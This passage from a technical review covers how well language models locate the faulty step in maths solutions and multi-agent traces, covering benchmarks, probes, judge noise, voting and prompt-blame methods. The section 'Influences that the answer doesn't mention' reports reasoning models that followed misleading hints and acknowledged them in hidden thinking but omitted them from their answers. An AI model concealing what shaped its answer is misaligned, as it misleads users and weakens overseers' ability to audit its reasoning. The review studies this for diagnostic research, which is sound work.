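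Separate calls don't always help. On GSM8K, the easiest part of the benchmark, they lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 83.9 to 80.3. In a related experiment on choosing among complete solutions, models rejected more solutions with correct answers when they checked step by step than when they judged each solution as a whole.

Some of those rejections were correct. The researchers examined 90 solutions by Llama 3.1 70B that had the right final answer but contained a step the 7-billion-parameter model had flagged. In 44.4% of them, the first flagged step was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the slope of the line through the two points where two circles meet. Llama found both points, then wrongly stated that the circles do not meet at the origin, but still gave the correct slope.

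The other 55.6% were false alarms. In 23.3% of the solutions, the flagged step was correct reasoning, and in 18.9% it only restated the problem or announced a plan. In the remaining 13.3%, the step looked faulty because of where the program had divided the solution. A test that treats every solution with a right answer as sound would have counted all 90 flags as false alarms, including the 40 that were justified.

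In the paper's small test of self-evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, scored them, and submitted the one with the highest score. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to between 66.7% and 73.3%, depending on how much of its reasoning it read. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of five to seven problems. For the step-by-step checks, the researchers used the short summary the model writes after reasoning, because the reasoning itself is long and full of abandoned attempts. The summary may leave out the step where the error began.

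### Long traces from agents

Agent traces can be much longer than mathematics solutions, and a late step may depend on a web page or file that another agent opened much earlier. Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of the decisive step appears in the first section, built the Who&When benchmark to test diagnosis on such traces. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs, and these traces have at most 10 steps. The other 58 traces come from Magentic-One, a system of five hand-designed agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

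The diagnosing model has to name the decisive step and the agent responsible for it. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the model reads the trace one step at a time and decides after each whether it contains the mistake. The process stops at the first "yes".
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until only one step is left.

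The table shows how often GPT-4o named the exact step, with and without the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Way of asking | Algorithm-generated, with answer | Algorithm-generated, without answer | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
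| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Without the correct answer, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on the short traces, however the question was asked. It named the responsible agent correctly in 51–55% of runs when it read the whole trace at once, but in only 26–35% when it read step by step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent requires a view of the whole run, whereas finding one step in a long text requires close attention to each part. Combining the two methods, by first choosing an agent and then checking only that agent's steps, raised exact-step accuracy on the hand-crafted traces to 12.3% but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading.

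All three methods did worse on longer traces, and their exact-step accuracy was close to zero on traces with 93 to 130 steps. Some decline is inevitable because longer traces have more steps to choose from. Errors in judgement also accumulate. If a model reading step by step wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 63% chance of getting past 9 of them without a false alarm, but only an 8% chance of getting past 49. Binary search needs seven correct choices to find one step among 128, and if each choice is right 80% of the time, all seven will be right only 21% of the time.

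A diagnosis that is a few steps off can still help someone who will read the trace anyway. On the hand-crafted traces, the model's answer from a single reading was within five steps of the labelled step in 43.1% of cases.

### Scores of newer models

Two papers show how well other models do with prompting alone. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for models that read the whole trace at once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) lists scores for several newer models. This Zheng group is not the one that built ProcessBench. The table gives exact-step accuracy.

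| Model | Reported by | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Rafi and colleagues | 21.9% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rafi and colleagues | 25.9% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rafi and colleagues | 29.5% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rafi and colleagues | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |
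| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues correspond to only 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, and the team probably used step-by-step prompting. With 28 runs, one more correct answer adds 3.6 points, so the ranking of the newer models is not very reliable. Their improvement over the 2025 models is more credible, especially on the hand-crafted traces.

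Overall ability evidently matters a lot in this task. On Zheng and colleagues' hand-crafted traces, the five commercial models scored between 25.0% and 39.3%, while seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters scored between 0% and 10.7%. Zheng and colleagues call the newer models' lead over small open ones on these traces modest, which seems to understate the gap. They also conclude that larger models are not consistently better, which was true among the small models.

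### Searching a trace in stages

Rafi and colleagues try to make long traces manageable by dividing the diagnosis into smaller judgements, while other methods filter the trace or check it against fixed constraints. In their method, FALAT, the diagnosing model first describes how the work should have gone, seeing only the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. Withholding the steps at this stage is meant to keep the model from adopting the agents' mistaken assumptions.

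The model next divides the trace into short sections and summarises each at two levels of detail, keeping the original text for reference. It then selects as candidates the steps that depart from the expected course or whose actions don't match their stated reasoning.

FALAT then labels how each candidate affects later ones. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error or be unaffected by it, and some steps have no effect on anything after them. In the pens trace, step 3 builds on step 2, so FALAT would blame step 2. The method discards candidates whose effects never reach the final answer and keeps up to three of the rest. The model judges whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer, and it chooses the earliest step for which it would. Finally, it compares this step with the two on either side and changes its answer if one of them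 seems more likely to be the error. FALAT doesn't rerun the agents to test a correction, so it relies on the model's judgment of what the correction would have done.

FALAT's best exact-step accuracy was 46.0% on algorithm-generated traces, using the model MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones, using DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes, scored 37.3% and 10.3% with the same two models. Most of FALAT's errors on long traces were more than five steps from the label. When Rafi and colleagues accepted answers within five steps, accuracy was still only 43–53%, depending on the model.

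They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-5.4 mini as the diagnosing model. Removing the summaries lowered accuracy the most, from 42.0% to 31.7% on the algorithm-generated traces and from 22.2% to 17.2% on the hand-crafted ones. Removing the description of how the work should have gone lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the short traces but made almost no difference on the long ones.

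Rafi and colleagues conclude that structured search provides something that stronger models alone do not. Their comparison with prompting alone does not establish this, because they did not prompt the same three models without the method. The later results weaken the claim further, because four of the five newer models matched or exceeded 46.0% on the short traces and three exceeded 29.1% on the long ones, all without a special search procedure. This comparison is rough, since Zheng and colleagues tested fewer runs, and FALAT might well improve the newer models too.

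### Fuller records of what the agents saw

Some diagnoses fail because the trace lacks the necessary information. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt and history it received. If an agent doesn't use a fact, the reader can't tell whether the agent had received it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

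TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in April 2026, contains 220 failed runs and adds these inputs, along with the results of tool calls and details of how the system was set up. The runs come from Magentic-One, a system that assembles its own teams, and SWE-agent, which uses a single model to fix software. A run's decisive step is the point where failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check it, misses the error, the missed check is the decisive step.

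The next table shows exact-step accuracy as Chen and colleagues removed information. In the second method, the diagnosing model could look up parts of the record as needed.

| Information available | Whole record at once | Looking up parts as needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 28% | 30% |
| Without system details | 21% | 23% |
| Without agents' inputs | 18% | 19% |
| Without either | 16% | 17% |

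With the second method, the full record also improved accuracy at naming the responsible agent, from 54% to 66%. Letting the diagnosing model rerun parts of the failed run raised exact-step accuracy further, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

The fuller records are much longer, yet they improved the diagnosis, so length is not a problem in itself if the extra material explains what happened. But length does affect which reading method works best. With these records, reading everything at once gave 28.1% exact-step accuracy, compared with 16.7% for step by step and 12.9% for binary search. On Who&When, reading everything at once had been the least accurate of the three by this measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that the accumulated context became too long for the model when it read step by step.

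The distance between an error and its first visible effect may matter more than the trace's total length. In Magentic-One runs, the diagnosing model found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the trace, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan may cause no obvious trouble until many steps later, while a failed action near the end is easy to see. The other two systems showed no such trend.

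Even people who know the systems well find some of these cases difficult. The annotators' initial agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. A model that disagrees with the final label is therefore not always clearly wrong.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

A model that answers wrongly may have failed to recognise the faulty step, or it may have picked up signs of the fault but not used them in its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested these two explanations on the seven small open models, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families.

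As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of every step in a trace. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise the decisive step from these numbers. For a step with activations x, rescaled to a common range, the probe calculates

s(x) = w · x + b

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled traces. On a new trace, the probe predicts that the highest-scoring step is the one at fault. Training the probe doesn't change the language model, so a successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information about which step is at fault.

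In the second experiment, which they call grafting, Zheng and colleagues tried to get this information into the model's answer. Grafting uses attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of a text a model draws on as it writes. On the training traces, they looked for "locator" heads, whose attention just before the model answered fell most often on the labelled step. They also identified "writer" heads, which contributed most to the step number the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

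On a new trace, each locator head votes for the step that receives most of its attention. The program then adjusts the output z of each writer head to favour the winning step's number:

z ← z + β (‖z_all‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here v is the direction that most increases the chance that the model writes that number, and β sets the strength of the change. The fraction scales the change to the combined output of all the heads in that layer, z_all. The method needs labelled traces to choose the heads, but not to diagnose a new run.

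The table compares exact-step accuracy on the algorithm-generated traces. The prompting column gives the best result from three ways of asking.

| Model | Best prompting | Linear probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
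| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

Probes and grafting also beat prompting for every model on the hand-crafted traces. Probes scored 17.9–28.6% and grafting scored 10.7–28.6%, while each model's best prompting result was between 3.6% and 17.9%.

In the Qwen family, the probe's accuracy rose with model size, while the accuracy of the models' answers fell. If the probe measures how well a model reads a trace, the larger models read traces better but were worse at reporting what they detected. A low score from prompting would then understate what a small model can detect.

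The evidence doesn't quite show that the models know the answer, though Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The probe was trained on labelled traces, so it could have picked up the benchmark's conventions about which error counts, which the prompted models had no chance to learn. It could also rely on position, because activations usually carry information about where a step comes in a text. If decisive steps tend to fall in certain places, the probe could do fairly well without detecting any error. Zheng and colleagues do not report a comparison with a probe given only each step's position.

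Grafting is somewhat stronger evidence that the information is usable, because the model's own attention selects the step. But the researchers chose the locator heads by how well they matched the labels, so a head that usually attends to a position where errors are common could also pass the test.

Better reporting would solve only part of the problem, because even the best probe missed more than half of the decisive steps in the short traces and more than two thirds in the long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better than the probe on both sets through prompting alone. It is unknown whether the newer models also encode more than they report, because probing and grafting require access to a model's activations, which developers of commercial models don't normally provide.

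## Random variation, false alarms and repeated votes

A model that reads the same trace twice may give two different diagnoses. Suppose a developer asks ten times which step of the pens trace went wrong, and the model names step 2 six times and step 3 four times. Its answers contain random variation, or noise, but taking the most common one would still give the right step. Voting would not help if the model named step 2 every time but always called it an arithmetic slip because it never considered the rounding rule. That is a bias, and the most common answer would contain the same wrong explanation as all the others.

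Agreement between runs therefore mixes two things, which *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for audits of medical reasoning, reports separately:

share of cases with the same verdict every time = share always right + share always wrong

Suppose a model diagnoses each trace several times. If it gives the same diagnosis every time on 80% of traces, and that diagnosis is right on 50% of all traces, then it consistently gives the same wrong diagnosis on the other 30%. We can only measure this split on traces where the correct diagnosis is already known.

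### How often a model disagrees with itself

Most measurements of repeatability concern verdicts on whole answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the model Luna repeated 82 of its judgements and reached the same verdict in 71, or 87%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose repeatedly between the same pairs of answers on 29 tasks. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, but this average is a poor guide to whether a particular verdict would be repeated, because the flips were concentrated in certain tasks. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate was 56% on one reasoning task.

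Detailed verdicts can be much less repeatable. In *VeeReview* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored software changes written by AI agents. Over three identical runs, the overall score stayed the same for only 5 of 19 software changes. The scores didn't move in a consistent direction, so the differences could largely cancel out in an average. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna looked for the faulty step in four sets of agent traces, and the standard deviation of its accuracy over three runs was between 0.5 and 3.7 points. Accuracy can stay this steady even if many individual diagnoses change from run to run, because those changes can also cancel out.

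*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing repeated diagnosis. In that study, models diagnosed 289 failed agent runs three times each. GPT-5.1 often blamed different steps for the same run, though its repeated diagnoses varied less than diagnoses from different models.

In and colleagues argue that this variation is not all noise, because experts disagree too. Three experts marked every step they considered responsible for a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2% and only one marked 56.1%. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. On this view, several readings by one model can reveal several reasonable explanations. That is plausible, although models could disagree as often as people do but about different steps. Better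 evidence is that steps the model blamed in more of its readings tended to be blamed by more experts. On a ranking score from 0 to 1 that rewards this match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on the longer traces, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

### Temperature, wording and order

Much of the random variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely word. Earlier experiments summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that model judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. But answers can still differ at temperature 0, because a server processes requests in groups, and the grouping can alter tiny rounding errors, which is enough to change a word and everything after it.

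Lowering the temperature does not remove bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Depending on the model, the higher temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variation between repeated scores, yet the average strictness of all eleven models moved by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. According to the paper, averaging more scores from a biased judge makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the bias.

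In and colleagues recommend a temperature above 0 so that repeated readings can differ, but their results support this only weakly. Qwen3-8B's ranking score rose from 0.39 at temperature 0 to 0.48 at 0.3, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 at both temperatures 0 and 1, and the other three models changed little.

The instructions can matter far more than the temperature. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied errors in which a solver notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for these errors in solutions to maths problems in eleven languages, and native speakers reviewed a sample. Two independent reviewers agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.659), but neither agreed with the model much more than chance would predict.

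Beesetty then gave the same model the reviewers' instructions, which had a narrower definition, an example and a plain yes-or-no question. On the 106 cases where everyone gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second reviewer rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The reviewers had seen the same example, which may have encouraged them to read the definition in the same narrow way. Even so, the earlier low agreement was mostly due to the model's prompt rather than a limit of the model.

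The order in which the program tested for error types mattered just as much. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type, and the program assigned each failure to the first type that fitted. The share of failures labelled "noticed and dropped" ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order. Rerunning the program in the same order would not have revealed this effect, but swapping just two tests changed the most common error type for eleven of the twelve solvers.

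How the trace is presented also affects the answer. When a log had no step numbers, models sometimes named a step past the end of the log. *DoVer* (2025) added explicit step numbers and got substantially better accuracy, but it was still around 20% even with GPT-5. Rewording the faulty step, however, hardly affected Claude Sonnet 5's answers, and Xu and Gao found the same for GPT-4.1.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

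In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured consistency and accuracy on the same cases. They asked four models to name the faulty lines in Java programs, a task that resembles finding the wrong step in a trace. They sent each model the same request 13 times at temperature 0 and counted an answer as right only if it named all the faulty lines and no others.

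Thirteen answers form 78 pairs, and consistency is the share of those pairs that match. If twelve answers are the same and one differs, 66 pairs match, so consistency is 85%. The table shows results for 163 programs with deliberately inserted bugs.

| Model | Right in a single call | Right at least once in ten calls | Median consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.0% | 51.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.2% | 54.7% | 100% |
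| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.7% | 50.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9% | 68.7% | 71.8% |

GPT-4.1 mini typically gave the same answer all 13 times, but it was right less than half the time, and ten attempts helped with only another 5% of the bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent but more accurate, and it had more to gain from repetition if something else could pick out the right answer. Some answers counted as wrong named some of the faulty lines. No model found the exact lines for more than 6% of 395 bugs from real projects, even with ten attempts, unless it also had the bug report.

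A flaw in a problem can cause the same misdiagnosis in many solutions. In two of Beesetty's problems, the answer key counts one owner's 702 puppies as spotted, which gives 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations don't say these puppies are spotted, so the text supports an answer of 11%, which the Bengali solutions typically gave. With its original instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 blamed the solver for dropping a detail in 27 of 32 such solutions. Human reviewers did so in 4 in the first round and 8 in the second. One reviewer pointed out, unprompted, that the problem never mentioned the spots.

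### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate diagnosing model can produce mostly false alarms if few solutions are wrong. Samanta and colleagues measured this when they ran their correction method without an answer key, using the model's own judgement to decide whether to try again. Averaged over the rounds of correction, one such judgement had a recall of 68.3% and a specificity of 66.9%.

Applied to 1,000 solutions, those rates give the following numbers:

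| | 30% of solutions wrong | 10% of solutions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions flagged | 205 of 300 | 68 of 100 |
| Correct solutions flagged | 232 of 700 | 298 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 19% |

The model is equally good at checking solutions in both columns, but the second has more false alarms because it has more correct solutions to flag by mistake. A flag from this model is therefore less likely to mark a real error when the solver is better. Strong solvers' errors are also harder to detect, which lowers that likelihood further.

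Checking every step creates many more chances for a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a correct 30-step trace is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

To bring the 45% down to 5%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.17%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in traces with an unusual style or method, which would lower the 45% by an amount that depends on the traces.

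### Estimating how many solutions are really wrong

A developer may only want to know what share of solutions are wrong, for example to compare two prompts. Simply counting flags gives a misleading answer, but the count can be corrected if the model's recall and specificity are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Flags come from wrong solutions that the model catches and correct ones that it flags by mistake:

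flag rate = recall × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the first column of the table above, the model flags 437 of 1,000 solutions, a rate of 43.7%. The formula recovers the true share of wrong solutions:

(0.437 + 0.669 − 1) / (0.683 + 0.669 − 1) = 0.106 / 0.352 ≈ 0.30

The formula fails when recall and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. This happens when a model flags the same share of right and wrong solutions, such as 40% of each, so that its flags carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small errors in the inputs have large effects when the sum is close to 1. The denominator here is only 0.352, and a small labelled sample can easily put specificity off by five points. If the true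 specificity were five points lower than measured, the estimate should have been about 19%, and if it were five points higher, about 39%.

The formula can also give impossible results. With these rates, a flag rate below 33.1% gives a negative share of wrong solutions, and one above 68.3% gives a share over 100%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often items in different reviews were similar, and set negative results to zero. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's recall and specificity on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 others, assuming the rates stayed the same.

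That assumption is risky for diagnosis. Recall depends heavily on which model wrote the solutions, so rates measured on one solver's work may be wrong for another's. A new prompt may also change the kinds of errors the solver makes. Even a perfect estimate of the total doesn't show which flags are right.

### Why repeated votes change so little

Samanta and colleagues tried to improve the model's judgement by asking for nine verdicts on each answer. They tested three rules for combining the verdicts: treat the answer as wrong if any, most or all of them were "wrong".

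| Rule | Recall | Specificity | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Majority of nine | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The "any" rule caught almost every wrong answer but sent most of the right ones back for correction. Requiring all nine verdicts had the opposite effect. The majority rule was hardly better than a single verdict. Under every rule, the share of right answers broken was larger than the share of wrong answers fixed. Since those are shares of two different groups, the net effect also depends on what proportion of answers were right to begin with. If more than about 37% were right, all four rules broke more answers than they fixed.

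If the nine verdicts had been independent and each as accurate as the single verdict, a majority vote would have done much better, with a recall of about 88% and a specificity of about 86%. All nine would have flagged a wrong answer only about 3% of the time, but they actually did so 34.7% of the time. Evidently, the model catches some errors nearly every time and misses others nearly every time, and voting can correct only the cases in between.

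Voting can still help a lot when the noise is large, as it did for QwQ-32B-Preview on ProcessBench. *StepWiser* (2025), which trained models to judge individual steps, found consistent but modest gains from voting on the same benchmark.

Shared errors also recur when the whole vote is repeated. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B wrote many plans for a task, and the most common plan won. In 24 of 25 cases where a wrong plan had beaten a correct one, the same wrong plan won again in another run.

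Using different models helps, though less than the number of models suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number of independent votes above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Among the most accurate models in the study, the correlation was 0.56, which limits any number of them to the equivalent of less than two independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result for nine models from seven families, whose majority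 vote was at most negligibly more accurate than the best single model.

Panels of different models still seem better at locating failures than repeated readings by one model. In and colleagues compared three readings by one model with one reading each by three models. On the longer traces, the best single model had a ranking score of 0.44 and the best trio 0.50. On the shorter ones, the scores were 0.79 and 0.82.

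### When the model flags an error but cannot name the step

A contradiction in the model's own answers helped Samanta and colleagues more than the votes did. Sometimes the model judged an answer wrong but found no wrong step when asked for the first one. The correction loop stopped when this happened, when the model accepted an answer, or when the loop reached the maximum number of rounds.

| Why the loop stopped | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
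|---|---|---|
| The model accepted the answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| It flagged an error but named no step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| It reached the maximum number of rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Stopping doesn't change an answer, so the damage in the second row must have come from earlier rounds. The model had flagged a right answer, marked one of its steps as wrong and replaced the answer with a wrong one. In a later round, it flagged an error again but could not locate it.

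As a safeguard, the method returns the solver's first answer whenever the loop ends in either of the last two ways. It returns a corrected answer only if the model eventually accepts it. With this rule, the method fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round and outperformed two earlier self-correction methods on seven of the eight models. The researchers designed the rule after finding these rates on the same benchmarks, so its advantage may be smaller on new problems.

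The safeguard discards doubtful corrections but does not change the model's judgement. Specificity fell sharply in later rounds, no doubt partly because correct answers that the model recognises leave the loop early, while those it misjudges stay in. It makes sense for readers of a diagnosis to ask for the faulty step as well as the verdict, and to put little trust in an error flag that doesn't identify one.

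### Having further calls check the first judgement

Voting counts answers without using the reasons given for them. In *RTLC* (2026), a model first produced several verdicts on a question, then compared the arguments for them in a final call and chose one. Its choice differed from the majority verdict on 24 questions and was correct on 18 of them.

*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to locating failures. A judge reads the whole trace and proposes a decisive step, giving separate reasons for three claims: the step is a mistake, it is the earliest one that mattered, and correcting it would have made the run succeed. Three evaluators, each a separate model call, then check one claim each and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. A fourth check uses fixed rules to check whether the proposed step matches the log.

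If the four scores add up to more than 350, the process stops. Otherwise, the judge sees the criticisms and proposes a step again. If no proposal passes before the rounds run out, the process uses the one with the highest total. In the pens trace, a proposal of step 3 should fail the second check, because step 2 had already lost the 20p.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the Who&When traces without giving the models the correct answers to the agents' tasks. The table compares the method's exact-step accuracy with that of a single reading.

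| Model | Algorithm-generated, one reading | Algorithm-generated, RAFFLES | Hand-crafted, one reading | Hand-crafted, RAFFLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 43.7% | 6.9% | 20.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.3% | 44.4% | 3.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.4% | 51.6% | 3.4% | 22.4% |

With up to five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 27.6% on the hand-crafted traces.

The gains are large on the short, algorithm-generated traces, but on the long ones other ways of reading came close. gpt-oss-20b also scored 22.4% when it read step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 20.7% with binary search, one fewer correct trace than with RAFFLES. The single-reading scores may also be unusually low. Rafi and colleagues later reported considerably higher scores for Claude Sonnet 4 reading whole traces at once, which would make RAFFLES's lead much smaller, though the two set-ups may differ. Zhu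 and colleagues compared RAFFLES with four other methods, but none was a vote among repeated readings, so the results don't show whether checking reasons works better than counting answers.

A second experiment, on mathematics solutions, suggests that much of the benefit comes before any rechecking. On one set, Claude Sonnet 4 located 73.6% of the first errors with an ordinary prompt and 82.4% when it had to give structured reasons in a single pass. Rechecking through two rounds of criticism raised this only to 84.9%. On another set, rechecking contributed more than the structured prompt. The structured prompt raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.4%, and criticism then raised it to 75.3%.

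The evaluators can also share the judge's mistakes, even without self-preference. In 20.6% of the algorithm-generated traces and 17.2% of the hand-crafted ones, the same wrong step persisted through every round. Zhu and colleagues attribute these cases to consistently overconfident evaluators.

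## Blaming part of the prompt by reading the trace

It is harder to check a claim that part of the prompt caused a failure than a claim that step 2 of the trace is wrong. Anyone can check step 2 by reading it, but blaming the prompt implies that the solver would have succeeded with a different one, and the trace shows only what the solver did with the prompt it had.

Even when part of a prompt does cause failures, it may not cause all of them. Suppose a solver fails in 70 of 100 runs with a certain rule in its prompt, and in 20 of 100 without it. If deleting the rule never causes a new failure, the rule caused 50 of the 70 failures, and the other 20 would have happened anyway. A model that blames the rule for all 70 is right about 50 of them, or 71%, and it may not be able to tell from the traces which 50 those are.

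The cause can also be something missing from the prompt. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompt faults into six groups, and several of the faults are omissions, such as leaving out the output format or a fact the model needs. A solver that lacks a fact may guess, so the trace contains the guess but no mention of what was missing. Another fault occurs when a conversation grows longer than the model can process and the solver loses an early instruction that a developer can still see in the prompt.

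### Influences that the answer doesn't mention

A solver may also use part of a prompt without mentioning it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how 12 open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint in the prompt. For the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, it compares the model's thinking text, usually thousands of tokens long, with the answer shown to the user.

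In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers.

A diagnosing model that sees only gpt-oss-120B's answers would therefore have no sign that the hint played a part, but one that also sees the thinking text would usually have a good clue. Some of the models would probably have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, so the 10,506 cases slightly overstate its influence. The hints were also conspicuous. A model may have even less reason to mention an ordinary formatting rule, but these experiments did not test that.

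### From failed cases to an edit

Despite these difficulties, many methods for improving prompts, such as GEPA and ETGPO, rely on a model to work out what is wrong with a prompt. The model reads failures on practice problems, usually along with the prompt and the correct answers, and explains what in the prompt led to the failures. The same model or another one then rewrites the prompt.

Some of these methods describe the model's feedback as a "textual gradient". In ordinary machine learning, a gradient shows how a small change in each of a model's parameters would change its error. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, write out the analogy as follows, where θ is the prompt, ŷ is the solver's answer and L is the evaluation of that answer:

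∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) × (∂L/∂ŷ)

The last factor corresponds to asking the model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, which the model can often work out by comparing the answer with the correct one. The factor before it corresponds to asking how a change in the prompt would change the answer. In real training, a computer calculates this factor exactly. Here the model has to guess it from the text, and this guess is the claim about a run that never took place.

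Some systems restrict the guess to a fixed list of causes. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this to repair an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and software around the model. The diagnosing model reads a failed trace and the current settings, and must choose one of six causes.

| Cause | Part to blame | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | Prompt | Vague instructions or conflicting goals |
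| Tool definition error | Tools | Invalid calls or arguments |
| Missing skill | Library of reusable routines | No routine for a task the agent needs to do |
| Middleware mismatch | Software that runs the agent | Faulty loop, retries or handling of context |
| Memory overflow | Long-term memory | Outdated memories or failed retrieval |
| Agent error | None | The harness doesn't explain the failure |

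The model also rates the severity, cites an event in the trace as evidence, and proposes a specific change. The program combines the proposals from many failures, favouring those that recur, and tests the result. It keeps an edit only if the edit raises success on the kind of failure it targets without lowering success on other tasks.

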